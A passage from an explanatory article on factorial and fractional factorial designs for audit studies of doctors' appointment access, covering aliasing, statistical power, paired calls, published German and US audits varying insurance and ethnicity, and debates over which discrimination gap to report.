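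Clinical researchers use factorial trials for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a depression trial that needed 632 participants to test seven treatment components together. Testing each component in a separate experiment of that size would have taken more than 4,400 participants.

The bundled audit is an extreme case of this scheme that uses only 2 of the 32 profiles. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an industrial example with four runs of a chemical process, in which the lower temperature is always paired with the stronger catalyst. The third and fourth runs repeat the first two, so they can't separate the effect of the temperature from that of the catalyst either.

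Statisticians call this aliasing, which means that a reduced design can't separate two effects because they always vary together. Pashley and Bind (2019), in *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, show that an aliased estimate is the sum of all the effects in its group, some possibly with a minus sign. When a team uses 2 of 32 profiles, the payer's group has 16 members: the five main effects, the ten three-way interactions and the five-way interaction. The two-way and four-way interactions cancel, as the payer × ZIP interaction did in the four-profile example. So with five traits, the main effects need not add up exactly to the bundled gap. The difference consists of three-way and five-way interactions, which are often small.

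### Using 16 of the 32 profiles

A fraction is a subset of the profiles, and a well-chosen one loses little information. In this example, a detail is "typical" if it is more common among Medicaid patients. The typical details are Medicaid itself, the low-income ZIP, the Hispanic name, Spanish and, by assumption, the out-of-state number. For the standard half fraction, the team keeps the 16 profiles with one, three or five typical details and drops those with none, two or four.

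Among these 16, a Medicaid patient always has an even number of the other four typical details and a private patient always has an odd number. Half of each group still lives in the low-income ZIP, a quarter of each lives there and speaks Spanish, and an eighth of each lives there, speaks Spanish and has a Hispanic name. The groups differ only in how all four details combine. A false payer effect can therefore arise only from a four-way interaction of ZIP, name, language and phone, meaning a reaction to all four together that no smaller combination explains.

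The table of aliases in the course notes *Fractional factorial designs* pairs every main effect in this design with a four-way interaction and every two-way interaction with a three-way one. Statisticians call the design resolution V because the shortest combination of traits that stays constant throughout it contains five traits. *Multiphase optimization of a multicomponent intervention for informal dementia caregivers*, a trial protocol, uses a half fraction to test five kinds of support in 16 conditions instead of 32 while protecting estimates of the main effects and two-way interactions.

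Researchers usually justify a fractional factorial design by the effect hierarchy principle, which holds that simple effects tend to be larger than complicated ones. The data from the fraction can't test this assumption. It seems safe for four-way interactions, since few schedulers are likely to weigh payer, address, name, language and area code in such an intricate pattern. It is less safe for two-way interactions, because an office might easily treat Spanish differently depending on whether the caller has a Hispanic name.

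*Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables* (Collins, Dziak and Li, 2009) recommends choosing between a full and a fractional factorial design based on the resources each requires. In a factory or a clinic, each extra condition may need its own set-up or trained staff. In an audit, an extra profile is mostly another row in a calling schedule, and the number of calls doesn't change. With five traits, a team can usually use all 32 profiles. A fraction becomes more attractive with eight traits, which would make 256 profiles.

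Many readers will also want to compare the Medicaid patient who has all the typical details with the private patient who has none of them. The standard half fraction includes only the first of these patients, so the team has to estimate the full gap from the separate effects.

### What goes wrong with eight profiles

A team might reduce the number of profiles further, to eight. One way is to use every combination of payer, ZIP and name, and set the other two details by rule. Payer × ZIP determines the language, so the patient speaks Spanish if the payer and ZIP are both typical or both atypical. Payer × name determines the phone number in the same way.

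| Payer | ZIP | Name | Language | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | High-income | White | Spanish | Out-of-state |
| Private | High-income | Hispanic | Spanish | Local |
| Private | Low-income | White | English | Out-of-state |
| Private | Low-income | Hispanic | English | Local |
| Medicaid | High-income | White | English | Local |
| Medicaid | High-income | Hispanic | English | Out-of-state |
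| Medicaid | Low-income | White | Spanish | Local |
| Medicaid | Low-income | Hispanic | Spanish | Out-of-state |

The design balances each patient detail across payers, but not the combination of language and ZIP. Within each payer, half of the patients live in the low-income ZIP, half speak Spanish, half have a Hispanic name and half have an out-of-state number. However, half of the Medicaid patients both speak Spanish and live in the low-income ZIP, while no private patient does.

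Suppose the payer makes no difference to any office, but offices refuse 50% of Spanish speakers from low-income ZIP codes and 30% of other patients. In this design, offices would refuse 30% of the private patients and an average of 40% of the Medicaid patients. The audit would then show a 10-point payer effect that does not exist.

The payer effect is aliased with the ZIP × language interaction, the name × phone interaction and the five-way interaction, so the design gives a single estimate for all four. The first two interactions are the main concern because two-way interactions are quite likely to exist. As with bundled profiles, making more calls narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias.

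Each of the table's eight combinations of the four proxies occurs with only one payer. The team can fix this by adding the same eight combinations with the other payer, which gives 16 profiles and the same proxy combinations for each payer. Only the five-way interaction can then be mistaken for a payer effect. In practice, the team can call each office again and change only the insurance, which makes the audit a paired one.

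### How many requests does it take?

The precision of an effect depends on the number of requests *N* and on σ, the standard deviation of the outcome. With equal numbers in every profile and independent requests, a main effect is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 requests each. An interaction adds and subtracts four averages of *N*/4 requests. The standard errors are

$$SE_{\text{main}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{interaction}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

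The first formula follows from the sampling variance that Dasgupta and colleagues derive. It assumes that σ is the same for every profile and omits a term that reflects how much the effect varies between offices. Nobody can estimate that term, and omitting it can make the standard error too large but not too small.

An audit has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors with the usual 5% test. For a yes-or-no outcome such as an appointment offer, σ is at most 0.5, reached when half of the requests lead to an offer. At that value, 1,600 requests give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for a main effect and 5 for an interaction, so the audit has an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of about 7 points or an interaction of about 14.

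An audit large enough to detect the payer effect is often too small to show whether that effect depends on the ZIP code. Detecting a 7-point interaction takes 6,400 requests. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, which is a reasonable guess for many pairs of traits, detecting it takes 16 times as many requests as detecting the main effect.

*IMPROVE-2* planned on the same 632 people for main effects and interactions, with a target effect of 0.2 standard deviations for both. That sample size works for both if researchers define an interaction as half the difference of differences, as Dasgupta and colleagues do. On that scale, an interaction of 0.2 is a difference of differences of 0.4, so the trial can detect a difference of differences only if it is at least twice as large as the target main effect.

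Detecting differences in waits usually requires larger samples than the average waits suggest. If the waits in the four-profile example had a standard deviation of 15 days, an audit with 1,600 requests could reliably detect a payer effect of at least 2.1 days and an interaction of at least 4.2 days. The true payer effect and the true interaction are both 2 days, so the payer effect would be just below its detection limit and the interaction would be far below its own.

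### Two requests to each office

In the paired version, each office receives two requests that differ only in the payer, and the team randomises the proxies across offices. One office might hear from two Spanish-speaking patients, one with Medicaid and one with private insurance, who both have Hispanic names, low-income addresses and local phone numbers. The next office might hear from two English speakers with White names. The earlier precautions about names, street addresses, phone numbers and the order of the calls still apply.

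The team assigns each of the 16 combinations of the four proxies to 50 of the 800 offices. For each office, the team then calculates the average of its responses to the two patients and the difference between those responses.

The average difference between paired calls to the same office gives the payer effect. Comparing the differences at offices given low-income addresses with those at offices given high-income addresses gives the payer × ZIP interaction. Both estimates use differences within offices, so an office's general willingness to see new patients cancels out. No office receives calls with both types of address, so the effect of the ZIP code itself must be estimated by comparing average results between offices. The same is true of interactions between two proxies, such as ZIP × language. Differences among the offices add noise to these comparisons.

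How much this matters depends on ρ, the correlation between the two responses from the same office. The pairing multiplies the standard errors of the payer effect and its interactions by √(1 − ρ) and those of the proxies and their interactions by √(1 + ρ). The following table gives the smallest effects, in percentage points, that 1,600 requests can detect with 80% power when σ is 0.5:

| Effect | Comparison in the paired design | 1,600 offices, one request each | 800 offices, ρ = 0.12 | 800 offices, ρ = 0.5 |
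|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payer** | Within offices | 7.0 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| **Payer × one proxy** | Within offices | 14.0 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| **One proxy** | Between offices | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| **Proxy × proxy** | Between offices | 14.0 | 14.8 | 17.2 |

The correlation of 0.12 comes from the counts for the 273 clinics in Cook County and is lower than one might expect. With a correlation this low, pairing estimates the payer effect only slightly more precisely for the same number of calls. But it needs only half as many offices, which matters when a county has only 800 in the specialty. *Using Power Analysis to Choose the Unit of Randomization, Outcome, and Approach* explains that in clinical trials with a fixed number of independent units, power depends on the level at which researchers randomise.

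This layout suits an audit whose main question is about insurance. A team that cared mostly about addresses could instead vary the ZIP code within offices and the payer between them. Calling each office four times would let the team estimate the effects of payer, ZIP code and their interaction within offices, but would give staff more chances to recognise the caller.

The paired layout also changes which fraction to use. The standard half fraction doesn't work, because changing only the payer always turns a profile that the team kept into one that it dropped. The team can instead take a fraction of the proxy combinations and pair each one with both payers. *Fractional factorial designs* includes a design of this kind, from a factory experiment on the height of springs. It has five factors, and each level of one factor occurs equally often with every combination of the other four that the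 experimenters used. If the payer takes the place of that factor, the team keeps the eight combinations with none, two or four typical proxies and uses each with both payers. This gives the same 16 profiles as the repaired version of the eight-profile design.

In that fraction, the payer is aliased only with the five-way interaction, and payer × ZIP only with a four-way one. The proxies' own effects are harder to separate. ZIP × name is aliased with language × phone, for example, and each proxy's main effect is aliased with a three-way interaction of the other proxies. Both bundled patients are included, but they go to different offices, each to an eighth of the sample. The team can therefore observe the full bundled gap only by comparing two small groups of offices.

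### Requests that are not independent

Analysts often treat the 1,600 requests in a paired audit as if they came from 1,600 offices. When ρ is 0.5, this makes the interval for the payer too wide, so the audit may miss a real effect. It also makes the interval for the ZIP code too narrow, so a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one about 11% of the time. Using one difference and one average per office avoids both errors. So does a regression with standard errors clustered by office, which allows for the correlation between requests to the same office.

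Offices may also resemble one another because they belong to the same hospital group or share a booking line. Even a small correlation within groups can greatly increase the sample a study needs when the groups are large. *Guideline evaluation and implementation mechanisms in school health services (GuideMe)* is the protocol for a factorial trial that assigns whole schools to eight conditions. It assumes a correlation of only 0.05 between students at the same school, with about 30 students per school. By the formula for a main effect, about 350 independent students would be enough to detect the target effect, but the protocol gives a required sample of 1,080.

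If a team gives all the offices on one booking line the same combination of proxies, the line becomes the unit for every comparison of proxies. Forty offices on one line then provide much less information about addresses than 40 offices with separate lines. Sampling one office from each line is usually simpler, and it also makes the calls harder for an operator to notice.

### Combinations that hardly exist

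A full factorial design creates some patients with unlikely combinations of details. A patient named Claire Hoffman who speaks only Spanish will puzzle many receptionists, and if they doubt that she is real, their responses will reflect that suspicion.

Dropping a combination does little harm to the estimate of the payer effect if the team drops it for both payers. Without Spanish speakers with White names, the remaining 24 of the 32 profiles cover English speakers with White or Hispanic names and Spanish speakers with Hispanic names. Each of these three groups still occurs with both payers in both ZIP codes. The team can estimate the effect of the name among English speakers and the effect of language among patients with Hispanic names. It loses only the interactions that involve both name and language.

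The team can't calculate either main effect if a combination is missing for one payer. In the example of the four waits, the 11 would be unknown if no plausible Medicaid patient lived in the high-income ZIP. The team could still say that Medicaid adds 3 days in the low-income ZIP and that the address adds 6 days for private patients. If it fits a regression with payer and ZIP but no interaction, the software will report a payer effect of 3 days without any warning. That estimate is based on a wait of 13 days for the missing patient (10 + 3), when the true figure is 11.

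Pashley and Bind warn about such hidden assumptions. They work with observational data on how four pesticides affect body weight, where some combinations of exposure may never occur, and they compare ways of handling one missing combination out of eight. Suppose an audit varies payer, ZIP and language but has no Medicaid patient who speaks English in the high-income ZIP. The team can drop the matching privately insured patient and average the payer effect over the three remaining backgrounds. This average is a valid comparison of payers, but only for those three backgrounds. It equals the full main effect only if the payer effect in the missing background equals the average of the other three.

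The team could instead use two backgrounds, English speakers in the low-income ZIP and Spanish speakers in the high-income ZIP. The payer would be aliased only with the three-way interaction. This design gives an estimate closer to the full main effect if that interaction is small, but it leaves three of the seven available profiles unused. Either choice is defensible if the team explains which patients the estimate describes.

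Any repair is also limited, because the full main effect includes the response that offices would have given to the missing patient, and Pashley and Bind point out that this response has to be well defined. It is well defined for a Medicaid patient with an unusual address. If the patient's stated salary is far above Medicaid's income limit, however, the effect is hard to define, and the team should leave that background out of its question.

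### When an interaction is not significant

After the calls, many analysts test the interactions, find none significant, and drop them from the model. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, examined 27 factorial experiments published in leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen used a "short" model without interactions. When Muralidharan and colleagues included the interactions, more than half of the results lost statistical significance.

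In the example of the four waits, the true interaction is 2 days. With 1,600 requests and a standard deviation of 15 days, its estimate has a standard error of 1.5 days, so a test would find it significant only about 26% of the time. A team that drops nonsignificant interactions would remove this one in the other 74% of audits. It would then probably report that Medicaid adds about 2 days, give or take 1.5, wherever the patient lives.

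For patients in the high-income ZIP, the true payer effect is 1 day, but the short model's reported 95% interval would contain it only about 74% of the time. A correct interval for those patients uses only the 800 requests with high-income addresses, and its margin is about 2.1 days either way. The short model looks more precise because it also uses requests from the low-income ZIP, where the payer effect is three times as large.

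The 2-day estimate of the main effect is still correct, because leaving out the interaction in a balanced design doesn't bias the average over the two ZIP codes. The error is to present this average as the effect in each ZIP code. Muralidharan and colleagues are mostly concerned with experiments in which researchers want the effect of one programme without the others, which corresponds to the 1 day here.

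Keeping all the interactions can appear to require far more requests, largely because of how the levels are coded. In a model with five traits and levels coded 0 and 1, the payer coefficient compares only two of the 32 profiles, with 50 requests each, so it can reliably detect only differences of at least 28 percentage points. If the team codes the levels −1 and +1, the same model uses all 1,600 requests to estimate the payer effect and can detect a difference of 7 points. Keeping the interactions then barely reduces the precision of the main effects.

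Before the first call, a team should decide whether it wants the average payer effect or the effect for a particular kind of patient, and set the sample size accordingly. It should report each payer × proxy interaction with its interval, whether or not it is significant. In the invented audit, a typical interval would run from about −1 to 5 days, which is compatible with either no interaction or a Medicaid penalty 5 days longer in poor neighbourhoods.

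## What have audits found when they varied insurance and ethnicity independently?

Halla, Kah and Sausgruber (2021), in *Testing for Ethnic Discrimination in Outpatient Health Care*, emailed 3,224 doctors' offices in Germany's 79 largest cities and asked each for its next possible appointment. The patient had either public or private insurance and was named either Christian Schmidt or Ahmet Yilmaz. (People of Turkish origin are Germany's largest ethnic minority.) These combinations gave four patient profiles, as in the invented audit of payer and ZIP code, and the team randomly assigned one to each office.

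### Emails to 3,224 German offices

The sample came from the German Yellow Pages and included 1,552 dentists, 638 ophthalmologists, 629 orthopaedists and 405 dermatologists. The patient had a loose filling, an inflamed eye, back pain or a rash, depending on the specialty. These complaints need prompt attention but usually only one visit, so offices had little reason to think about future income from the patient. He said he was on holiday and would be home on Monday, which made it natural to email instead of phoning. Both patients' email addresses contained the year 1973, which suggested they were the same age.

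Each office received only one email, because two similar messages might have made staff suspicious. The team also avoided small towns, where doctors might discuss the emails with each other, and cancelled any appointment as soon as an office offered it.

The table gives the share of emails that led to an appointment. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published rates and the number of emails in each group.

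| | Private insurance | Public insurance | Payer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Christian Schmidt** | 54% (50 to 57) | 42% (39 to 46) | 11 points (7 to 16) |
| **Ahmet Yilmaz** | 54% (51 to 58) | 40% (37 to 43) | 14 points (9 to 19) |
| **Name gap (Schmidt minus Yilmaz)** | 0 points (−5 to 4) | 2 points (−3 to 7) | |

Averaged over the two names, privately insured patients got an appointment in 54% of cases and publicly insured patients in 41%, a main effect of 13 points (interval 9 to 16). Averaged over insurance type, the appointment rate was 0.9 points higher for Schmidt than for Yilmaz (−2.5 to 4.3), a difference that chance could easily explain. The insurance gap was 2.6 points larger for Yilmaz, but the interval for this interaction includes zero (−4.2 to 9.4).

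The average ethnic gap at these offices was probably no more than about 4 points, though a gap of 2 or 3 is still possible. The estimate for publicly insured patients alone is less precise because it uses only half the emails. The team had an 80% chance of detecting a name gap among these patients only if the gap was about 7 points or more.

Insurance hardly affected the wait for patients who were offered an appointment, which averaged about six days and was only a third of a day shorter for the privately insured. Werbeck and colleagues had found almost the reverse when they called German specialists, with a small gap in offers and a large one in waits. Halla and colleagues suggest that the choice of specialists and treatments explains the difference. An office that receives an urgent request may either fit the patient in within days or offer nothing, so a gap between insurance groups would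 appear in offers rather than waits.

### Why the emails named the insurer and used flawless German

An email has no voice to suggest ethnicity or class, and its wording stays the same, whereas a caller who knows the study's purpose may unconsciously act differently for different patients. Yilmaz's message was also in flawless German, so nothing in it suggested that he would have trouble talking to the doctor.

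This makes the comparison of names cleaner but narrower, because it covers only a man with a Turkish name who writes perfect German. Someone who phones with a strong accent might well be treated differently. The audit also used only one name for each group. Those names probably made the patient's background clear to offices, since an earlier test of German welfare offices used a similar pair, Michael Schäfer and Mustafa Yilmaz, and found strong effects.

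Naming the insurer matters because German fees depend on the type of insurance, not the patient. Once an office knows the insurance, it cannot learn anything more about the fee or the risk of non-payment from a Turkish name. Wisniewski and Walker's callers in Texas, by contrast, did not say how they would pay unless the scheduler asked.

Halla and colleagues go too far in concluding that the German system leaves essentially no grounds for statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to beliefs about the average member of their group. A Turkish name could still lead a receptionist to expect a missed appointment or a longer visit. If the audit had found a large ethnic gap, Halla and colleagues could not have been sure that the cause was taste-based discrimination, which comes from dislike of the group. Since the audit found almost no gap, such beliefs evidently had little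 overall effect on these offices.

The payer comparison isn't protected from guesses in the same way. Employees could choose private insurance only if they earned more than a threshold, €62,550 a year when the study came out, so naming a private insurer suggests a good income. The team also represented public insurance only with AOK, the most common choice, and private insurance only with a premium Allianz plan that reimburses relatively high fees. The 13-point difference may therefore overstate the advantage of an ordinary private plan.

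### Dentists did not fit the pattern

Halla and colleagues consider higher private fees the most plausible cause of the payer gap. They check this against an American estimate that a 10% rise in Medicaid fees increases appointment offers by 1.25 percentage points. At that rate, fees twice as high would produce a gap of 12.5 points, almost exactly what they found.

This agreement is less impressive when the results are split by specialty. Private insurance raised the chance of an appointment by about 20 percentage points at ophthalmologists', dermatologists' and orthopaedists' offices, but by only about 3 points (−2 to 8) at dentists' offices. Dentists made up nearly half the sample, so the 13-point average is well below the effect for the other three specialties and well above the effect for dentists.

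Dentists earn more from private patients. One dentist told the team that treating the loose filling would bring in about €127 from a private patient and €66 from a public one. That ratio is at least as large as the 1.5 to 1.9 that Halla and colleagues cite for the other three specialties. If the fee ratio alone determined the gap, dentists should have had one of the largest gaps.

Halla and colleagues suggest that competition may explain the exception. The cities averaged 67 dentists per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 6 to 9 doctors in each of the other specialties. A dentist with empty slots has a reason to accept a patient at either fee, while an ophthalmologist with a full calendar can choose. This explanation is plausible, but dentists differ from the other specialists in many ways besides their number.

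### Ethnic differences where doctors were scarce

Competition could also limit ethnic discrimination, because a doctor who turns away patients out of dislike loses income only if other patients don't fill the gaps. Halla and colleagues tested this by splitting each specialty into cities with few doctors per head and cities with many. (They call the first group "low concentration", which can confuse readers, since economists usually use the term for markets with a lot of competition.)

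In the cities with few doctors, Schmidt got an appointment 6.0 percentage points more often than Yilmaz when both had public insurance (−0.7 to 12.7). In the cities with many doctors, Schmidt got one 1.8 percentage points less often (−8.7 to 5.1). Halla and colleagues describe this as suggestive evidence of ethnic discrimination where competition is weak.

They also report a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of market (*p* = 0.039). But that test compares Yilmaz's success rate in the two kinds of market, whereas the question is whether the gap between him and Schmidt differs. The two gaps differ by 7.8 points, with an interval from about −1.8 to 17.4 and a *p*-value of about 0.11.

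The number of comparisons weakens the evidence further. The published tables divide the sample into 14 overlapping subsamples by politics, city size, foreign population, Turkish population, density of doctors and specialty. Even if names had no effect, we would expect about one of the 14 to show a gap among publicly insured patients as strong as the 6-point one. Cities with many Turkish residents had a gap of almost the same size, 5.7 points, but Halla and colleagues don't treat it as evidence of discrimination. This audit doesn't establish that competition protects Turkish patients, though a new one designed around the density of doctors would be worth doing.

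### American calls for an aunt or uncle

The largest American counterpart is the Longitudinal Access to Physicians Study, which began in 2013. Student assistants phone primary care doctors nationwide and request a first physical examination for an aunt or uncle. The patient has a Black, Hispanic or White name, and has Medicaid, Medicare, private insurance or no insurance. The patient's sex also varies, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 kinds of patient. The team assigns patients to doctors at random, and each doctor gets one call.

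When a student calls on behalf of a relative, the scheduler never hears the patient's voice, so the same student can call for patients of any ethnicity without changing accent.

Sharma, Mitra and Stano (2015) published the first results, from calls to 922 doctors, in *Insurance, Race/Ethnicity, and Sex in the Search for a New Physician*. They describe the disparities as much larger than those in earlier assessments. Williams (2015), in a university press release titled *Research shows access to primary care doctors lacking for some*, reports that the share of calls that led to an appointment ranged from 70% for White men who would pay for themselves to 14% for Hispanic women with Medicaid.

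Payer, ethnicity and sex all differ between these two patients, so the 56-point difference is a bundled gap, even though the audit has a factorial design. Choosing the best and worst of 24 profiles also exaggerates the difference. If the team divided its calls evenly, each profile had only about 38. Suppose Medicaid patients get appointments 35% of the time and everyone else 60%, regardless of ethnicity or sex. With 38 calls per profile, the highest rate among the 18 other profiles would average about 75%, and the lowest among the six Medicaid profiles would average about 25%. The difference between them would typically be about 50 points, twice the true gap of 25.

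Accounts of the 2015 study's ethnic results differ. Halla and colleagues say that it found no robust differences between ethnic groups. Portland State University's *PSU researchers identify inequities in access to primary care* says that non-White women were the least likely to get appointments, and the study's abstract stresses the importance of including ethnicity and sex. Neither the abstract nor the university's accounts give an ethnic gap with insurance held fixed, so they don't settle the disagreement. Both descriptions could be true if non-White women had the lowest rates but the sample was too small to show that ethnicity was the reason. With about 307 calls for each ethnic group, the study could reliably detect only an ethnic gap of around 11 points or more.

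### The larger American sample

*Mediators of Discrimination in Primary Care Appointment Access* (Wisniewski, Walker and colleagues, 2021) uses far more data, from calls made from 2013 to 2016. A Tulane University press release by O'Malley Gipson, *Research uncovers how provider offices discriminate against patients seeking primary care*, gives the main estimates from 11,030 completed calls. Medicaid patients received "27.6% fewer" appointment offers than privately insured patients.

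The 27.6% difference is almost certainly in percentage points. In *Foreign Physicians*, Walker, Wisniewski and colleagues (2023) analysed the 7,427 of these calls for which they knew where the doctor was born. Their estimates imply that about 62% of privately insured patients were offered an appointment and that the rate for Medicaid patients was about 26 points lower. A relative fall of 27.6% from 62% would be only about 17 points.

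The ethnic gaps were much smaller. Hispanic women received offers 6.4 points less often than White women, and Black women 3.9 points less often. Men of all three groups were 3.0 to 3.6 points behind White women, so White men were at about the same disadvantage as Black women. In the subset that Walker and colleagues analysed, a Hispanic name lowered the offer rate by 4 points (interval 1 to 6), averaged over the sexes and payers. A Black name lowered it by 1 point, with an interval from a 3-point fall to a 2-point rise.

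According to O'Malley Gipson, the team found no differences by race or sex among patients with Medicaid or Medicare. Among uninsured patients, Hispanic men and women received fewer offers than White women. This fits the explanation for the German result, because an office has more reason to guess about payment when no insurer will pay. But each kind of patient accounts for only about 460 calls, so a comparison between Hispanic and White women with Medicaid, for example, could reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more. The team could easily have missed a 6-point gap among Medicaid patients.

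The design also lets auditors check the reasons offices give for refusing patients. Random assignment gave every ethnic group about the same mix of insurance, yet offices accepted White women's insurance more often than anyone else's. For some patients, then, the answer "we don't take your insurance" must have depended on something besides the insurance. An auditor who classified refusals by their stated reasons would have attributed these entirely to insurance.

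A smaller payer gap doesn't always mean better access for Medicaid patients. Walker and colleagues estimated a gap of 38 percentage points for foreign-born doctors and 23 points for US-born doctors. US-born doctors offered appointments to about 35% of Medicaid patients, slightly less than the 39% for foreign-born doctors. Their gap was smaller because they also offered appointments to far fewer privately insured patients (58%, compared with 77%).

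Portland State University also describes a follow-up in which Medicaid patients were only 6% less likely to get an appointment in states where Medicaid and Medicare paid the same fees. That agrees with the earlier fee studies, but states choose their own fees and differ in other ways. Uninsured patients were less likely to get an appointment in states with higher Medicaid fees than in states with lower ones. Higher fees may lead offices to see more Medicaid patients, leaving fewer slots for people without insurance.

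### Related designs in New York and the South

Kugelmass (2016) held insurance constant in *"Sorry, I'm Not Accepting New Patients"*. According to Halla and colleagues' summary, 320 psychotherapists in New York received voice messages that used names and speech patterns to suggest the patient's race, class and gender. Therapists were less likely to offer appointments to Black patients than to White ones. Because insurance didn't vary, it can't explain that gap, but the audit also can't show how much insurance matters or whether a different payer would have widened the racial gap.

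Kugelmass's result is less favourable to Black patients than that of the American audit in which callers sought appointments for an aunt or uncle. In that audit, a Black name made little difference on average. The two are hard to compare because Kugelmass tested therapists and the other audit tested primary care doctors. Kugelmass also signalled race through a way of speaking as well as a name, so the gap may partly reflect the voice.

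Wisniewski, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Disparities in Access to Appointments for Contraceptive Services*, varied recent incarceration as well as insurance and ethnicity. In 2021, Black, Hispanic and White women phoned doctors in Alabama, Louisiana and Mississippi to request a contraception prescription. They varied their insurance and, in half the calls, mentioned having recently been in prison or jail. Medicaid lowered the rate of appointment offers by 11 percentage points (interval 6 to 15). Recent incarceration lowered it by 5 points, but the interval runs from a 10-point fall to a 1-point rise, so the paper's conclusion that recently incarcerated women have less access is not firmly established.

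### How much would a mismatched name have mattered?

These results show roughly how far off an audit would be if it gave minority names only to its publicly insured patients. In Germany, such an audit would have compared Schmidt with private insurance to Yilmaz with public insurance and found a gap of about 14 points, when the payer's main effect was 13. In the American calls, comparing privately insured White women with Hispanic women on Medicaid would give a gap of about 34 points if the two effects add up (27.6 + 6.4), almost a quarter more than the payer effect alone.

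Ethnicity can also affect access through insurance. Halla and colleagues note that 13% of German citizens born in Germany have private insurance, compared with 6% of people with a migrant background. If offices responded only to insurance, the first group would get appointments 42.9% of the time and the second 42.0%. The difference is small because few people in either group have private insurance.

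Each audit leaves other details untested:

| Audit | Varied independently | Payer gap averaged over ethnicity | Not varied as separate traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Germany, 2017–18** | Payer and name | 13 points | Language, sex, age, plan within each payer |
| **United States, 2013–16** | Payer, name and sex | About 28 points | Language, ZIP code, phone number |
| **New York therapists** | Race, class and gender | None, since insurance was constant | Payer |
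| **Three Southern states, 2021** | Payer, ethnicity and incarceration | 11 points | Language, ZIP code, phone number |

Language seems the most important omission, since the penalty for speaking Spanish was about 22 points among Medicaid patients in California, far larger than the penalty for a Hispanic name in any of these audits. Park and colleagues did cross insurance with the patient's language, but only in a small audit with an English-speaking caller.

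*Longitudinal Access to Physicians Study* (Sharma, 2026) is still running and is registered until 2030. Its 72 profiles cover the same 24 combinations of ethnicity, sex and payer. The team aims to make at least 40 calls per combination each year, or 960 calls a year. That is enough to reliably detect a gap of about 13 points between Medicaid and private insurance in one year, so the team could detect the payer gap if it remains near its earlier size. Detecting a 4-point gap between Hispanic and White patients takes about 7,350 calls, or nearly eight years at that rate. The registered profiles do not vary the patient's language or address.

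## Which gap should be reported: insurance alone, or the whole difference that patients meet?

A team that independently varies insurance status and the patient details correlated with it can calculate several gaps from the same calls, but researchers disagree about which one matters most.

Those who favour reporting the effect of insurance alone, with correlated patient details held fixed, want to know what causes the gap because the remedy depends on it. If Medicaid patients wait longer because nobody at the front desk speaks Spanish, the office needs an interpreter, and raising Medicaid fees may not help. The state can't tell which remedy to fund from a gap that combines the effects of insurance and language.

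Those who favour reporting the whole difference reply that real Medicaid patients often differ from privately insured patients in address, language and phone. Few resemble a test patient who has Medicaid but also has a privately insured patient's address and fluent English. An audit using such test patients could find a small gap, and officials could take it as proof that access is nearly equal even if most people on Medicaid wait far longer.

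The federal requirement of equal access for Medicaid patients falls between these positions. It compares Medicaid patients with other people in the same area, which roughly holds location constant but does not adjust for differences in language or phones.

### Separating a social category from its correlates

A deeper objection to the first position comes from work on race. To estimate a causal effect, researchers compare what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different. Nobody can reassign a person's race, and even if we imagine the person as another race, it is unclear what else should stay the same, since race has often influenced where people live, how they speak and what their parents named them.

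Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, avoid part of the problem by studying the trait that a decision-maker perceives instead of the trait itself. A researcher can't change a patient's ethnicity but can change the name on an email. The treatment then starts when the receptionist reads the name, and anything settled earlier, such as the patient's address, counts as background that the researcher can hold fixed.

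Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, argue that researchers should treat race as a collection of elements and study them separately. They recommend two designs. One exposes people to a racial cue, as the German emails did with a Turkish name. The other measures, within a group, the effect of an element that can change. The California calls were similar in form, since every patient had Medicaid and only the language differed. On this view, an accent or a neighbourhood may be part of race, so holding it fixed would remove part of what the audit set out to study.

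Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and argues that the counterfactual model of discrimination is wrong. She calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, meaning that the word, like "cruel", both describes an action and judges it. In her view, a causal comparison alone can't show that an action was discriminatory. One also needs an account of the social meanings and practices that make up the category, and a moral theory of how people in that category should be treated.

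These arguments are about race, and the argument about separability is much weaker for insurance. A woman who has Blue Cross in February can lose her job and have Medicaid in April, while her name, first language, phone number and usually her address stay the same. The comparison that an audit tries to create therefore often occurs in real life. The Berlin audit even swapped the insurance between two existing accounts.

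But the woman who lost her job also lost her income. A team can hold the address fixed, but it can't fully separate Medicaid from poverty. Arkansas came close to separating them when it bought private plans for people who qualified for Medicaid, because the plan changed while the income limit stayed the same.

Kohler-Hausmann's moral argument applies to insurance with little change. Even if an audit proved that offices make Medicaid patients wait longer because of Medicaid, it could not settle whether that is wrong, which depends on what doctors owe patients whose insurers pay less. The separability problem also remains for some proxies. Measuring the effect of a patient's name with the payer held fixed still means estimating how offices respond to a sign of ethnicity, with all the difficulties that Sen and Wasow describe.

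### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, offer a way to define both gaps within one framework. They begin with an invented study of cancer screening, in which a nurse practitioner writes up each patient's history and a physician then decides whether to recommend a test. Three economists look for racial discrimination:

- One gives Black and White patients identical files and scripts for the physician. White patients get slightly fewer recommendations.
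- Another gives them identical scripts but lets the nurse practitioner write the file. White patients get slightly more, because the nurse practitioner describes their histories in more serious language.
- The last compares patients who have the same underlying cancer status. White patients get many more, partly because Black patients less often know their family history.

None of the three has made a mistake. They held different things fixed, and that was enough to reverse the sign of the result.

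In this framework, direct discrimination is a difference in how a decision-maker treats two groups who present the same information. Total discrimination is the average difference in treatment between members of the groups who were equally qualified when they entered the system being studied. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that comes from direct discrimination in earlier decisions, which changed the person or the information they present. The size of the total depends on which earlier decisions the researcher chooses to include.

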